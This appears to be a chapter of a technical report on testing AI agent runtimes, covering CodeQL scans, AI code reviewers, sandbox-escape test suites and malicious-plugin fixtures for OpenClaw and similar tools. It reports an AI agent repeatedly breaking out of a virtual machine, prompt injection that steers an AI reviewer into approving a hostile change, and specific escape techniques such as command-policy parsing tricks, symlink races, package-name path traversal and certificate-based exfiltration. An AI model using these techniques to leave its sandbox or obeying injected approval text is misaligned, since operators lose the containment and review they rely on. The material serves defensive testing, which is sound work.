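CodeQL turns source code into a database and runs queries on it, including data-flow queries. OpenClaw uses CodeQL as a narrow first pass. Its security scan runs only queries that rarely give false alarms, keeps only results of high or critical severity, and covers six areas of the JavaScript and TypeScript code.

| Category | Code that the scan covers |
|---|---|
| Core authentication and secrets | Logins, stored credentials, the sandbox, scheduled jobs and the Gateway |
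| Channel runtime | Messaging adapters and the interfaces they use |
| Network requests | Checks on which addresses the agent may contact |
| MCP and tools | MCP servers, outgoing messages and the checks before a tool runs |
| Process execution | Shell commands, process launching and plugins that start processes |
| Plugin trust | Installing, finding and loading plugins |

OpenClaw counts seven categories, and the seventh is apparently the workflow code. The CodeQL scan was still in use in late 2026. It runs every hour on the main code. It skips any category whose files have not changed since the last successful scan, unless that scan is more than a day old. On a pull request, it runs only if the change touches certain folders, such as the main source code, the scripts or the workflows. A change to a bundled plugin that doesn't start processes may have to wait for an hourly scan, if one covers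 that plugin at all. CodeQL runs separately from the main CI workflow, so its findings do not by themselves fail the merge check that includes security-fast.

OpenClaw keeps the scan narrow on the grounds that more languages and plugins should wait until the existing scans have "stable runtime and signal". A separate scan checks code quality so that its findings do not bury the security ones. The macOS app has its own weekly scan because building the app takes most of the scan time, even when there is nothing to find.

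This is a sensible way to keep contributors reading the results, but it misses many vulnerabilities. Many of the OpenClaw advisories concern missing permission checks or identity checks that compare the wrong field. A query that follows untrusted text to a shell command won't find a Telegram adapter that trusts a username, even though the scan covers the adapter's code.

One of the quality scans covers code that opens network connections, and it avoids running a full CodeQL analysis on every pull request. A quick pattern search first checks the pull request for network calls and proxy settings. A match starts the full analysis, and any finding there fails the job. The full analysis also runs if GitHub does not supply the changed lines for one of the monitored files. Before the full analysis, the job tests its own queries, because a broken query would find nothing and appear to pass.

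### Microsoft's scans and exemptions

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source set of controls for AI agents, applies static checks to every pull request that adds or changes a plugin. Microsoft's *Security Scanning for Plugin Contributors* lists four tools: detect-secrets for credentials, pip-audit and npm audit for dependencies, and bandit for dangerous Python code. Further patterns flag dangerous code in JavaScript and shell scripts, such as a command that downloads a script and runs it immediately. Critical and high-severity findings block the merge, while lower ones only produce a warning. A known vulnerability blocks the merge if it scores 7.0 or higher out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale.

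The scanner also reads code blocks inside skills, which many code scanners would treat as documentation. It skips folders of examples, test data and build output, which avoids many false alarms. But the build output of a JavaScript plugin may be the code that runs, and a hostile contributor can read the list of skipped folders and hide code in one of them.

If a finding is harmless, the contributor can record an exemption in a file in the plugin's folder. Every exemption needs a reason of at least ten characters. An exemption for a critical or high finding also needs the approver's name and a tracking ticket. A temporary exemption needs an expiry date, after which the finding becomes active again. Microsoft also reviews exemptions every quarter and before a plugin moves to the curated marketplace.

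A written record of an exemption is much better than a scanner that someone has quietly switched off. But the contributor can write the exemption in the same pull request as the code, including the approver's name, so the record is of little use unless a reviewer confirms the approval. An exemption that covers a whole category of finding throughout a file also hides any new flaw of that kind added later. An exemption for a single line is safer, but it may stop matching when the code above it changes.

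### Flaws that the code does not show

The flaw in OpenClaw's command policy is hard for static checks to catch. The policy checks the text of the model's commands before they reach the shell, and the code looks reasonable, but the policy and the shell interpret the same text differently. Suwansathit and colleagues describe three ways to exploit this, all of which OpenClaw fixed in late February.

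- A shell removes a backslash followed by a line break. An attacker could put that pair in the middle of the symbols that tell the shell to run a nested command. OpenClaw did not recognise the nested command, but the shell joined the pieces and ran it.
- BusyBox is a single program that contains many tools, including a shell. When an operator permanently approved one of its shell commands, OpenClaw saved the approval for BusyBox itself, so any later command could run through it.
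- OpenClaw blocked the `--compress-program` option of the `sort` command, which makes `sort` start another program. But `sort` also accepts shortened options, and `--compress-prog` got through.

A data-flow tool reports nothing if somebody has marked the policy as a validator, and otherwise it reports every command the agent runs. To find these flaws from the source code, it would need an accurate model of the shell and of each permitted program.

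GitLab's July advisory, *OpenClaw's POSIX node system.run safe-bin allowlist could be widened by shell expansion* (2026), describes a recurrence of the problem, in which a check approved a command before the shell expanded it. The shell could then turn text that looked like one harmless argument into several, one of which named a file to read.

Developers could avoid part of the problem by passing the program and its arguments to the operating system as a list, without a shell. A pattern rule can enforce this on every pull request because it only has to look for calls that start a shell. Avoiding the shell would prevent the line-break trick and the July flaw, but not the problems with BusyBox and shortened options, because programs interpret their own arguments. To catch those, a tester has to run the real programs and compare their behavior with the policy's predictions.

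Other flaws depend on an operator's settings. GCVE's *GHSA-3xfw-4pmr-4xc5* (2026) covers an OpenClaw flaw that exists only if the operator has added `grep`, a text-search command, to the list of safe programs. The repository doesn't contain the operator's settings, and testing every combination isn't practical because just 20 independent on/off settings give about a million combinations.

Settings are easier to check on the machine where they are stored. For the Telegram flaw, OpenClaw's repair command, `openclaw doctor --fix`, runs on the operator's machine, finds usernames in the saved allowlist and replaces them with permanent account numbers. Static checks are also weak at finding races, in which a file changes after the runtime checks it but before it is used, because races depend on timing.

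### AI review of code changes

An AI reviewer reads a proposed change and comments on it as a human reviewer would. It could find flaws that the other checks miss, because it can use knowledge that nobody has written into a rule. This may include the facts that `/var/run` contains the Docker socket and that a Telegram username can pass to a new owner.

How useful such a reviewer is depends on the share of flawed changes it flags and the share of sound changes it flags by mistake. The second share often matters more because most changes are sound. If 10 of every 1,000 changes contain a security flaw, a reviewer that flags 80% of those and 5% of the rest would produce 8 correct warnings and about 50 false ones, so only about 14% of its warnings would be correct. If it flagged only 0.5% of the sound changes, about 62% of its warnings would be correct.

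A project could estimate both rates from its own history by giving the reviewer the changes that introduced known flaws and the changes that fixed them, then counting the warnings on each. The test is too easy for a model if its training data included the public advisories, so the flaws should have been disclosed after the model was trained.

The main objection is that a hostile change can mislead the model reviewing it, because the attacker also writes the comments, test names and description that the model reads. A comment could directly instruct the model to approve the change. It could also claim that an earlier function has already validated the path, which is harder to recognise as an attack. Khan's test on the copy of Cline's repository involved an issue title, not a code review, and used Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025. Newer models may resist that particular title, but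 a model reviewing code also reads text from strangers, and an attacker can keep rewriting that text until something works.

OpenClaw's ClawSweeper agent handles review requests for issues and pull requests. In July it also produced review reports on individual commits to the main code, but OpenClaw has since discontinued those reports. The job that passes requests to the agent does not download or run the contributor's code. OpenClaw tells its developers to always treat titles, comments, branch names and commit messages as untrusted data.

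These precautions, like Cline's promise of read-only automation, protect credentials and the build servers, but they don't stop a misled AI reviewer from calling a dangerous change safe. An AI reviewer should therefore be able to raise objections but not approve a change, grant an exemption or switch off another check. A hostile comment can then at most suppress the reviewer's warning, and the change still has to pass every other check.

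## Sandbox-escape test suites

Many sandbox flaws, like the command-policy flaws that static checks miss, appear only when real programs run. A sandbox-escape test attempts something the sandbox should prevent, then checks from outside the sandbox that the attempt failed. On Alice's server, a test could run a command in the container that tries to read her private keys, which she has not shared with the container.

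### What counts as an escape

An escape is an effect outside the limits that the developers promise for the sandbox. A failed attempt does not count as an escape. The limits come from the documentation and the operator's settings, so the same effect can be an escape in one product and normal behaviour in another.

Suppose a hostile line in the build log causes Alice's agent to look for her keys. The prompt injection has worked, but if the agent can't reach the keys from inside the container, it hasn't escaped the sandbox. If Alice had mounted her whole home folder in the container, the agent could read the keys without crossing any sandbox limit. The problem would then be that her policy allows a harmful action, and she would fix it by mounting less. If she had never turned the sandbox on, reading the keys wouldn't be an escape either.

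Users can easily run OpenClaw without a sandbox by accident. OpenClaw's *Modes, scope, and backend* lists "off" as the default mode, and the "non-main" mode leaves the agent's main session outside the sandbox. A suite should therefore first confirm that the session under test runs in the sandbox.

Escape tests can catch mistakes in how a policy is implemented, but they pass when the code correctly enforces a policy that is too permissive. *Takedown* (2025), a study of eight coding agents, found 15 security issues, which it attributes mainly to inadequate policies, such as allowing file operations outside the workspace, and to implementation mistakes.

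A vendor can also resolve a finding by changing what its documentation promises. Researchers at BeyondTrust reported that code in the sandbox mode of an Amazon service could send data out through DNS, the system that translates domain names into addresses. Amazon changed its documentation, and VPNCentral's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore sandbox bypass allows covert DNS C2 and data exfiltration* warns users not to treat that mode as a complete network block. Changing the documentation doesn't stop data from leaving, so a test report should say which version of the documentation it relied on.

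Vercel makes an unusually precise security promise for Vercel Sandbox, its hosted service for running untrusted code. The service runs each customer's code in a container inside a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel. For a bug bounty in August, Vercel (2026) stated that escaping the container but not the microVM would not count, because only the microVM is a security boundary. Reaching the host or another customer's sandbox would count, as would getting data past the firewall.

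### Turning promises into properties

A test cannot disprove the statement "the agent runs in isolation" until someone defines isolation. Testers therefore rewrite it as properties, which are statements that a single observation can disprove.

| Area | Property | What the tester watches from outside |
|---|---|---|
| File reads | Commands cannot obtain the contents of host files outside the shared folders | A random string in a planted host file |
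| File writes | Commands cannot create, change or delete such files | Host files before and after |
| Network | Data reaches only the listed destinations | An unlisted web server and DNS server |
| Processes | Commands cannot start or control programs on the host | The host's process list, and a fake Docker socket |
| Credentials | A key reaches only the service it belongs to | A fake key and two test servers |
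| Resources | Commands cannot exceed their share of memory, disk or time | The host's own measurements |
| Leftover data | A new sandbox contains nothing from an earlier one | A random string written by the earlier sandbox |

The last row is easy to forget because testers usually start each test with a fresh sandbox and assume it is empty. In September, Cloudflare (2026) disclosed that its Containers service could expose disk data from previous workloads, a flaw that outside researchers had discovered.

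Credentials need their own test even when the network rules work. Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* describes a flaw in Docker Sandboxes that let a developer-approved add-on send the developer's real API key to an attacker. Docker fixed it in version 0.55.0. A test with a fake key would check that the key reaches its intended service and no other server.

The properties also depend on the backend, the system that provides the sandbox. OpenClaw's comparison of three backends shows that Docker containers have no network access by default, while network access with the SSH backend depends on the remote machine. A test for "no network" should therefore pass on a default Docker installation, but on SSH it mostly checks the operator's own firewall.

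Each property must hold for every route into the runtime. Snyk's *Escaping the Agent* (2026) describes an OpenClaw web endpoint through which an authenticated program could call tools. The endpoint combined five kinds of tool policy but omitted the sandbox policy, so a sandboxed session could use tools that the operator had forbidden. Snyk submitted a fix that adds the missing policy. A unit test of the sandbox policy would have missed the flaw, because the endpoint never applied that policy. A tester can catch this kind of flaw by sending the same forbidden call through every endpoint and checking that the runtime refuses it each time.

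### Canaries and positive controls

A simple test might run a download command in the sandbox and pass if the command reports an error. But the command also reports an error if the sandbox image doesn't include the download program. It may also send data and then fail for another reason, so the tester needs evidence from outside the sandbox.

This evidence usually comes from a canary, which is a planted file, credential or address whose use reveals a breach. For file reads, the tester puts a random string in a host file, new for each run so that old data can't match it, and searches all output from the sandbox for that string. For network access, the tester runs a server that is not on the allowlist and watches for any contact, including DNS queries. Tuttle's Vercel post *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* (2026) lists a forgotten DNS resolver among the ways that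 data leaves an otherwise disconnected sandbox.

A canary that doesn't trigger doesn't prove that the sandbox blocked the escape, because the test may be monitoring the wrong place. A positive control checks for this by repeating the attempt with the limit lifted, when it should succeed.

```
function test_host_file_is_unreadable(sandbox):
    secret = random_text()
    write_on_host("/srv/canary/file", secret)
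    command = "echo started; cat /srv/canary/file"

    # positive control: share the folder, so the read should work
    output = sandbox.run(command, share = "/srv/canary")
    if secret not in output: return "invalid"

    # the test: the same command without the shared folder
    output = sandbox.run(command, share = nothing)
    if "started" not in output: return "invalid"
    if secret in output: return "escape"
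    return "held"
```

An "invalid" result should block a release, just as a skipped test should. Checking for the word "started" catches a different fault, in which the container never ran in the second half of the test.

A sandbox that blocks every action would pass every escape test, as long as the controls can lift its limits. The suite therefore needs a few ordinary tasks, such as reading a shared log file under the normal policy. If those fail, operators will probably switch the sandbox off.

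### Generating paths and settings

People who write test cases by hand tend to try the tricks they already know. In property-based testing, the tester instead writes a rule that should hold for all inputs, and a program generates inputs that might break it. When one does, the program looks for a smaller input that still fails, which makes the fault easier to understand. For file paths, the rule could be that any path the runtime accepts must open a file inside the workspace. The test should use the operating system to identify the file the runtime opened, because repeating the runtime's own path calculation would repeat its mistakes.

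A generator can build paths from a few awkward pieces, such as a parent-folder marker, a missing folder, an extra slash or a symbolic link (a file that redirects to another path). With eight kinds of piece and up to five pieces per path, there are

8 + 8² + 8³ + 8⁴ + 8⁵ = 37,448

paths. At a millisecond each, a computer can try them all in under 40 seconds. A generator that included the root folder would also quickly find the fault in the printed folder check described earlier, which fails to recognise `/` as a parent of the blocked folders.

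GitLab Advisory Database's *GHSA-qcc4-p59m-p54m* (2026) records a flaw from March that generated tests are well suited to catch. OpenClaw mishandled dangling links, whose targets do not exist, and so treated some paths as inside the workspace although they could lead outside it. Someone writing a test by hand would normally create the target before the link and so miss the dangling case, whereas a generator creates links both with and without existing targets.

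Fuzzing extends the same idea by running for hours and repeatedly altering the inputs, often favouring those that reach new parts of the code. Fuzzers traditionally look for crashes, but a runtime can let a command escape without crashing, so the fuzzer must also check the canaries. It can also compare two components that should agree. For example, Tuttle mentions hostnames that a policy engine and a proxy interpret differently, and a fuzzer could send the same hostnames to both and report any disagreement.

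### The race that Snyk reported

In the same February article, Snyk describes a race condition in OpenClaw's path validation. Before reading or writing a file for a sandboxed session, the runtime checked that the path stayed in the workspace and contained no symbolic links. It then opened the file using the same path. If, between these two steps, a program in the sandbox replaced the path with a symbolic link, the runtime would follow the link and open a file elsewhere on the host.

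The flaw affected reading, writing and editing files, applying patches, loading images and choosing the folder for a command. The exploit worked even when the operator had given the sandbox no access to the workspace. Snyk's attempts succeeded about 25% of the time.

Ordinary unit tests pass because nothing else touches the files while they run. A test gives the function a normal file, which it accepts, and then a link, which it refuses. Both answers are correct, and together the tests may execute every line of the check. There are three possible orders of events:

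- The path becomes a link before the check, and the runtime refuses it.
- The path becomes a link between the check and the use, and the runtime opens the wrong file.
- The path becomes a link after the use, which does no harm to that operation.

The unit tests don't cover the middle order. A test can reach it by changing the file repeatedly while the runtime works. At Snyk's success rate, a dozen attempts would probably trigger the escape. But the rate depends on the machine's speed and load, and a short test would probably pass if a partial fix made the escape much rarer.

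A forced-interleaving test removes chance from the timing. In test builds only, developers add a pause between the check and the use of the file, and the test changes the file during that pause.

```
canary = host file containing random text
path   = ordinary file in the workspace
fired  = false

runtime.after_path_check = function():
    fired = true
    make path refer to canary

output = runtime.read_file(path)

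assert fired
assert canary text is not in output
```

This test fails on the vulnerable code every time, so it can run on each pull request. A refusal from the runtime also counts as a pass, provided that the pause occurred. For longer operations, the test can try every order. If the runtime takes m steps and the interfering program takes k, there are

(m + k)! / (m! × k!)

orders, which is 28 for six steps and two. The number grows quickly, so testers usually have to group steps that cannot affect each other.

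Snyk points out that more path checks would not have fixed the flaw, because they shorten the gap between the check and the use without closing it. Its preferred design opens the path one folder at a time without following links, starting each step from a handle to the folder already open. A handle keeps referring to the same folder even if somebody renames it. OpenClaw runs on Node.js, which lacks the function this requires, so Snyk moved the file operations into the Docker container. A misleading link there can only lead to another file in the container, but the protection now depends on the container itself.

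This redesign also breaks the test, because without the old check the pause never happens and `assert fired` fails. A developer may then be tempted to delete the test, so a second test should start the operation through the normal tool interface and check a canary on the host. This second test is less certain to hit the vulnerable moment, but it keeps working when the internal code changes.

### The same class of flaw in another backend

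OpenClaw can also use a separate system called OpenShell for sandboxing. OpenClaw's *OpenShell* explains that this backend runs commands over SSH and has an optional mirror mode that synchronises the workspace. The backend therefore has its own code for handling files and links, and that code soon had similar flaws.

*GHSA-CWF8-44X6-32C2* (GitHub Advisory Database, April 2026) describes a sandbox escape through OpenClaw's mirror mode. OpenClaw's first fix only stopped mirror mode from copying hooks, which are files that can trigger commands. Version 2026.3.28 was still vulnerable, and a later change excluded symbolic links from both uploads and downloads. After the first fix, a regression test that tried to copy a hook would have passed, but a test of the write property with several kinds of file might well have failed.

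Later that month, OpenClaw patched four flaws that the security company Cyera had reported. Cyera's *Claw Chain* (2026) explains how an attacker could combine them after getting code into the sandbox, for example through a malicious plugin. Two of the flaws were race conditions in the OpenShell backend, between checking a file and using it. The GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-5h3g-6xhh-rg6p* (2026) covers the read race, which OpenClaw fixed by opening the file first and then verifying the opened file. Its *GHSA-wppj-c6mr-83jj* (2026) covers the write race, which OpenClaw fixed by rejecting unsafe links and using file helpers restricted to the permitted folder. Both advisories report that regression tests for the affected code passed before publication.

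Cyera rates the write race 9.6 out of 10, while the advisory gives it 5.3 on CVSS 3.1. The advisory's score is based on the assumptions that the attack is difficult and that its effects stay within the vulnerable component's area of authority. The second assumption seems wrong for a write outside the sandbox. A project that uses severity scores to decide which regression tests to keep could drop the test for this race because of that questionable assumption.

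The other two flaws Cyera reported also suggest tests. One let a command that had passed the command policy reveal environment variables. A test could put a fake key in those variables and check that it never appears in a command's output. The other flaw let a local program claim the owner's authority by setting a field in its own request. A test could send that claim with an ordinary user's token and check that the request is refused.

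The February race and the April races were in different code, so a regression test tied to the old function would not have found the new flaws. A better approach is to write one test for the property and run it on every combination of backend and file operation. Snyk lists six operations and OpenClaw currently has five backends, so the race test would have 30 versions.

Test coverage also depends on the operating system. The fix for the read race relies on a method of identifying open files that some platforms lack. Those platforms use a stricter fallback, which tests run only on Linux might never execute.

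Testing every sandbox configuration soon requires many runs. OpenClaw has two modes that turn the sandbox on, three scopes (which determine what shares a sandbox) and five backends. On three operating systems, that would give 2 × 3 × 5 × 3 = 90 combinations if all of them were possible. Fifteen well-chosen combinations are enough to include every pair of settings at least once. However, they can miss a flaw that appears only when three particular settings are combined, so it might be worth running all 90 before a major release.

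### A permitted file that the host later runs

The definition of an escape is harder to apply when the sandboxed command itself does nothing forbidden. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, Pillar Security, July 2026) describes seven findings in the coding tools Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In several, the agent wrote a file in the project folder, as the sandbox allowed, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran the file or acted on its contents. For example, a Cursor extension looked for Python interpreters and ran one that the agent could modify.

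Whether this is an escape depends on what the developers promised. If they promised only that the agent could not write outside the project folder, the sandbox worked. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* takes roughly this view, describing the agents as staying technically inside the box. But if the developers promised that the agent's code could not run on the host without approval, the sandbox failed. Most users would expect the second promise, which is broken even if the code runs after a delay or through a helper program.

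Not every such case should be called an escape. Suppose Alice's agent edits a build script, and Alice then runs it herself outside the sandbox. The agent's code has full access to her server, but few sandbox developers would promise to prevent that. The extension is different because it ran the code without Alice deciding to. Developers should state clearly which of these cases their promise covers.

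Cursor fixed the interpreter flaw. Google accepted the two Antigravity findings as valid but downgraded their severity, because an attacker would have to trick the user or get the user to trust a hostile repository. That argument is reasonable, although agents routinely read untrusted repositories.

A test must therefore continue after the sandboxed command ends. The tester should open the project in the real editor, with its usual extensions, and trigger the automatic actions that read project files. By putting a harmless canary program in one of those files, the tester can see whether anything on the host runs it. Cohen and colleagues recommend running the helpers under the agent's own policy where possible, and requiring approval when the agent changes files that can start programs. Each of these fixes gives the tester another property to check.

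### An allowlist and a certificate

Vercel's network rules are harder to test than they look. The operator lists the permitted domains, and according to Vercel, "everything else is denied by default," but in October the security startup AIR found a way around this restriction. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reports that sending a specially made certificate to an approved server could make that server contact one controlled by an attacker. Data could leave this way without the sandbox ever contacting the attacker's server.

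By Vercel's own account, this is an escape, because its bounty rules counted data exfiltration as a break of the network boundary. Tuttle also includes permitted destinations in the boundary and gives a trusted package service that relays data as an example of a bypass. If the promise covers only direct connections from the sandbox, it held.

A firewall cannot control what an approved server does with the data it receives. If an operator allows access to a public forum, for example, the agent can post a secret there without violating the policy. The certificate case is different because the operator approved a connection to the server and had no reason to expect that checking a certificate would pass data to someone else. The line between the two cases is not sharp, so it would help if vendors documented where they draw it.

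A test that records only the sandbox's own connections would pass despite the leak. To detect the leak, the tester has to monitor an unlisted server and include an approved server that processes certificates the way real ones do. Vercel's firewall is unlikely to detect it because the firewall normally reads the hostname at the start of an encrypted connection and passes the rest through without decrypting it.

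According to AIR, Vercel had not found a fix when Smalley wrote. One possible fix is to have the firewall terminate the encrypted connection and open a new one to the server, as it already does for some configured domains. This might stop certificates from the sandbox from reaching the server, but it could also break services that need them. Vercel can also add credentials at the firewall, which keeps them out of the sandbox and limits what a leak can expose.

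### How public projects test their sandboxes

OpenClaw has end-to-end tests that run in a real sandbox container. According to its CI documentation, a job selected to run them prepares the Docker sandbox image if the machine does not already have it. This precaution is useful because a missing image could leave the sandbox untested. The tests use Docker, so a pass provides little evidence about SSH or OpenShell.

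Many of the other tests with "docker" in their names don't test the sandbox. For example, one test in OpenClaw's list installs the runtime in a bare container, downloads a skill and checks that the right files arrive. It uses the container as a clean computer and doesn't try to break out of it. Counting Docker tests would therefore exaggerate how much the project tests its sandbox.

OpenShell runs end-to-end test suites on both Docker and Podman, another container system, and runs some tests only on Docker. As late as April, NVIDIA's NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw in OpenShell sandboxes, lacked end-to-end tests for ten features. A contributor, ShevaNguyen (2026), then proposed a script with 14 assertions to cover them. Most of the assertions check that the sandbox works, for instance that it produces logs, and some check that several sandboxes stay separate. The proposal left adding the script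 to the CI pipeline for a later change, so until then someone had to run it manually.

The Pillar findings suggest two tests for OpenAI's Codex. Codex ran a Git command without asking the user because the command's name suggested that it only read data, but certain arguments gave it side effects. OpenAI fixed this flaw in version 0.95.0 and paid a bounty for it as high severity. A good test would run each pre-approved command with generated arguments and watch for changed files and new processes. Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI could also reach the Docker socket on the host, which a test with the fake socket in the table above would have revealed. Cohen and colleagues list that flaw as fixed.

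An early version of Anthropic's sandbox runtime, which restricts the files and network that a command can use, mishandled an empty list of allowed domains. According to the documentation, an empty list meant no network access. But the code applied the network restrictions only if the list contained at least one domain, so an empty list allowed all network access on both macOS and Linux. A test with one allowed domain would have passed. A test generator that varied the settings as well as the commands would have caught the fault, because an empty list is among the first values that such generators try.

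The canary tests and forced-interleaving tests are deterministic and should take seconds once the image is ready, so they belong on every pull request that changes the sandbox. Fuzzing and the larger set of backends fit better in an hourly or nightly run. The release gate should repeat the whole suite on the packaged release candidate.

### What a pass supports

A pass means the listed properties held against the listed attempts on the tested version, backend and operating system. It doesn't measure how likely an attacker is to fail. If 30,000 randomly generated paths cause no escape, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 10,000 paths from that generator would cause one. But an attacker doesn't choose paths at random and needs only one that works.

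Skilled outsiders can try attacks that the suite's developers did not think of, but they miss flaws too. Vercel's bounty ran from 18 August to 1 September and offered up to $1 million in total. AIR published the certificate flaw six weeks later and believed it had existed for a long time. Before the bounty, Vercel also had an AI model without safeguards attack its sandbox. The model studied the kernel and wrote its own fuzzer but did not escape.

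Some escapes exploit flaws below the runtime's own code. In *PwnEscape*, Yibelo reports that the only critical finding in Vercel's bounty was a flaw in the Linux kernel. In *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, a post from the security firm Trail of Bits, Dinaburg (2026) found that an advanced AI agent could repeatedly break out of an ordinary virtual machine, even after he had updated the software.

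A runtime's developers usually can't fix the kernel or the virtual machine, but they can rerun the suite when those components change. For example, if a Docker update changes a default setting in a way that breaks one of the listed properties, a scheduled run on the newest supported versions would catch it.

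## Testing a runtime with deliberately malicious plugins

Testers install a malicious-plugin fixture, a harmless plugin that imitates hostile behaviour, to find out which of the runtime's protections still work once a hostile plugin is installed. Such a plugin can start from a stronger position than the hostile command in a sandbox-escape test, which runs inside a container, because the operator installs the plugin and the runtime then loads or starts its code.

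A runtime test assumes that the scanner has already let the plugin through, so it is separate from testing whether the scanner recognises the plugin as hostile. Kitchen Sink, for example, is a harmless OpenClaw plugin written for testing. The security audit that OpenClaw publishes for it reports that all 60 antivirus vendors rated it clean, while a static analysis raised two critical warnings about secrets in its code. In April, an AI reviewer had called an earlier version "suspicious", according to ClawHub's *OpenClaw Kitchen Sink* (2026), a page on OpenClaw's public plugin registry. Alice could not learn from any of these verdicts whether her runtime can stop a plugin from reading her private keys.

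If a scanner blocks the malicious test plugin during installation, the test never reaches the runtime protection it was meant to check and may still pass. Testers should therefore exempt the plugin from scanning.

### Keeping the fixtures harmless

A malicious test plugin has to do something that a tester can observe and that would be harmful in a real attack. For example, it can read a fake key, send it to a web server on the test machine, and write a marker file. Real malware would add risk without improving the test, since a runtime that lets a plugin take a fake key would let it take a real one. *SafeClawBench*, a set of 436 attack tasks for agents like OpenClaw, also uses marked fake credentials and runs each task in a containerised copy of a real platform.

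The local server should log what it receives, because contacting the server and sending it the key are different failures. OpenClaw's rules for container tests, reposted on skills.cat as *openclaw docker e2e authoring*, tell developers to log requests to fake servers and check their contents, "not just process success."

The test machine should have no route to the internet, and the malicious plugin should come from a local registry so that nobody installs it by accident. The plugin can also be built to stay inactive unless it finds a token created by the test. But if a fault keeps it inactive even when the token is present, every protection will appear to work, so each test needs a positive control in which the attack succeeds.

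### One fixture for each step

| Step | What the fixture does | Result that counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Name and metadata | Uses a name containing a parent-folder marker, and carries a random string | The string appears only in the plugin's own folder |
| Installation scripts | Writes a marker file and contacts the local server | No marker and no contact |
| Loading | Writes a marker as soon as its code runs, although the operator has not allowed it | No marker after the Gateway starts |
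| Permission requests | Gets approval for one conversation, then asks for another | The new request waits for an answer, and the plugin receives no messages from that conversation |
| Tool descriptions | Tells the model to pass the fake key to its tool | The key never appears in a call to the tool |
| Calls at run time | Tries to read the fake key and send it to the local server | The server receives no key |
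| Update | Adds an ability that the approved version lacked | The ability does not work until the operator approves it |
| Removal | Leaves a background process that contacts the server every second | Contact stops and does not resume after a restart |

As with sandbox escapes, each row applies only if the runtime promises the protection.

Several malicious fixtures can test the loading step. OpenClaw's *Compose operations* shows a "suspicious ownership" error, which blocks a plugin whose files belong to an unexpected user account. A fixture for this check would sit in a folder owned by another account. Another fixture would name a start file outside its own folder. In July, OpenClaw's nightly installation tests checked that a plugin loaded without "entry-escape" warnings, which apparently concern start files of this kind. That test shows only that the runtime gives no such warnings for a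 good plugin. A hostile test would check that the outside file never runs.

One OpenClaw permission test has a user approve a plugin once for one Discord channel, then checks that the plugin's request for a second channel stays pending. Another test in the same file checks that permanent approvals depend partly on the plugin's folder. This suggests a useful hostile case, in which the tester permanently approves one plugin, replaces it with a different one in the same folder, and checks whether the approval carries over to the replacement.

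The tester also needs to vary who approves requests. Before version 2026.5.12, users the operator had allowed to approve only commands could also approve Slack plugin actions, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-32906* (2026). A test in which an administrator answers every request would miss this flaw. The regression test needs an account that can approve only commands.

The tool-description test can use a short script instead of a real model. The script does what a model obeying the description would do: it tries to read the key, then passes on whatever it gets. If the sandbox is supposed to prevent access to the key, the runtime has to stop the script every time.

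Update tests should include a plugin that tries to use a capability it hasn't declared. OpenClaw's *Testing* mentions a step in which the operator consents to a plugin's capabilities after an upgrade, but a hostile author could leave one undeclared.

OpenClaw has a test that deletes a plugin's code before uninstalling it and checks that the uninstaller still clears the leftover state. This covers a damaged plugin, but a hostile one might also have added a scheduled job to the user's account. The runtime has no record of that job, so the tester has to monitor the machine itself after the uninstall.

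### A package name that moved files

OpenClaw once had a flaw in the first step of the table. OSV's *OpenClaw has a Path Traversal in Plugin Installation* (2026), which covers advisory GHSA-qrq5-wjgg-rvqw, explains how a package name could place files outside the plugin directory:

1. The attacker names a package `@malicious/..` in its metadata.
2. The installer drops the publisher's part of the name, `@malicious/`, and keeps `..`.
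3. It adds `..` to the path of the extensions folder, `~/.openclaw/extensions`.
4. The operating system reads `..` as "the folder above", so the plugin's files go into `~/.openclaw`.

The flaw affected versions from 2026.1.20 until version 2026.2.1, which fixed it by validating plugin IDs and checking that the final path stays within the extensions folder.

This flaw is a vulnerability even though OpenClaw trusts plugins, because it took effect during installation, and an operator can install a plugin without allowing it to load. The exposed folder holds the Gateway's settings, and OpenClaw's *Security Policy* (2026) treats anyone who can change that folder as a trusted operator. A plugin that had never run could therefore have overwritten files that control the whole runtime. OSV rates the flaw as high severity, although the attacker still needs somebody to install the package.

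A test that would have caught it installs a package containing a random string, then searches the disk for that string, excluding the original package and the download cache.

```
function test_install_location(name, ordinary):
    machine = new_disposable_machine()
    marker  = random_text()
    package = make_local_package(name, contents = marker)

    machine.install(package)
    copies = machine.find_files_containing(marker)

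    for file in copies:
        if file is not in a subfolder of "~/.openclaw/extensions":
            return "escape"

    # positive control: an ordinary plugin must really install
    if ordinary and copies is empty: return "invalid"
    return "held"
```

On the vulnerable versions, a package named `@malicious/..` produces the result "escape". The package should be a local file, because a registry might reject the name before the package reaches OpenClaw's installer. The expected folder must also match the documentation for the version under test, because install locations change between versions.

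The test should include less obvious names. The name `@malicious/.` resolves to the extensions folder itself, so a check that only keeps files inside that folder would let the package write among the other plugins. The vulnerable installer would also have used the same folder for `@alice/notes` and `@mallory/notes`, because it ignored the publisher. Installing both would show whether one publisher's plugin can replace another's.

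Some names are dangerous only on Windows. The affected versions also failed to remove backslashes, which separate folders on Windows but are ordinary characters in Linux filenames. A test with `..\..\x` could therefore pass on Linux and fail on Windows. In July, OpenClaw tested most plugin changes only on Linux, so this test might not have run on Windows for a pull request that changed the plugin installer.

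GitLab's advisory list includes two similar problems in other add-ons. A skill setting could place downloaded files outside the skill's tools folder, and archives could expand until they exhausted the machine's memory or disk. The first needs the same kind of location test. To test the second without filling a real disk, a tester can set a very low size limit and use an archive that slightly exceeds it.

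These tests are deterministic, so they suit per-change checks on the installer.

### Plugins inside the runtime's own process

Most of the table no longer applies once OpenClaw loads a native plugin. The February security policy treats plugins as trusted code with the same operating-system privileges as OpenClaw. It also describes the runtime's helper functions, such as the one that runs a command with a time limit, as conveniences rather than a sandbox boundary.

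Suppose a native plugin on Alice's server is written to steal her private key. It can open the file directly, because the Gateway's user account can open it. It could also alter data that the runtime uses to decide whether something needs approval. The runtime has no boundary that would stop such a plugin, so a test that requires it to do so would fail on every version, and that result would be consistent with OpenClaw's policy.

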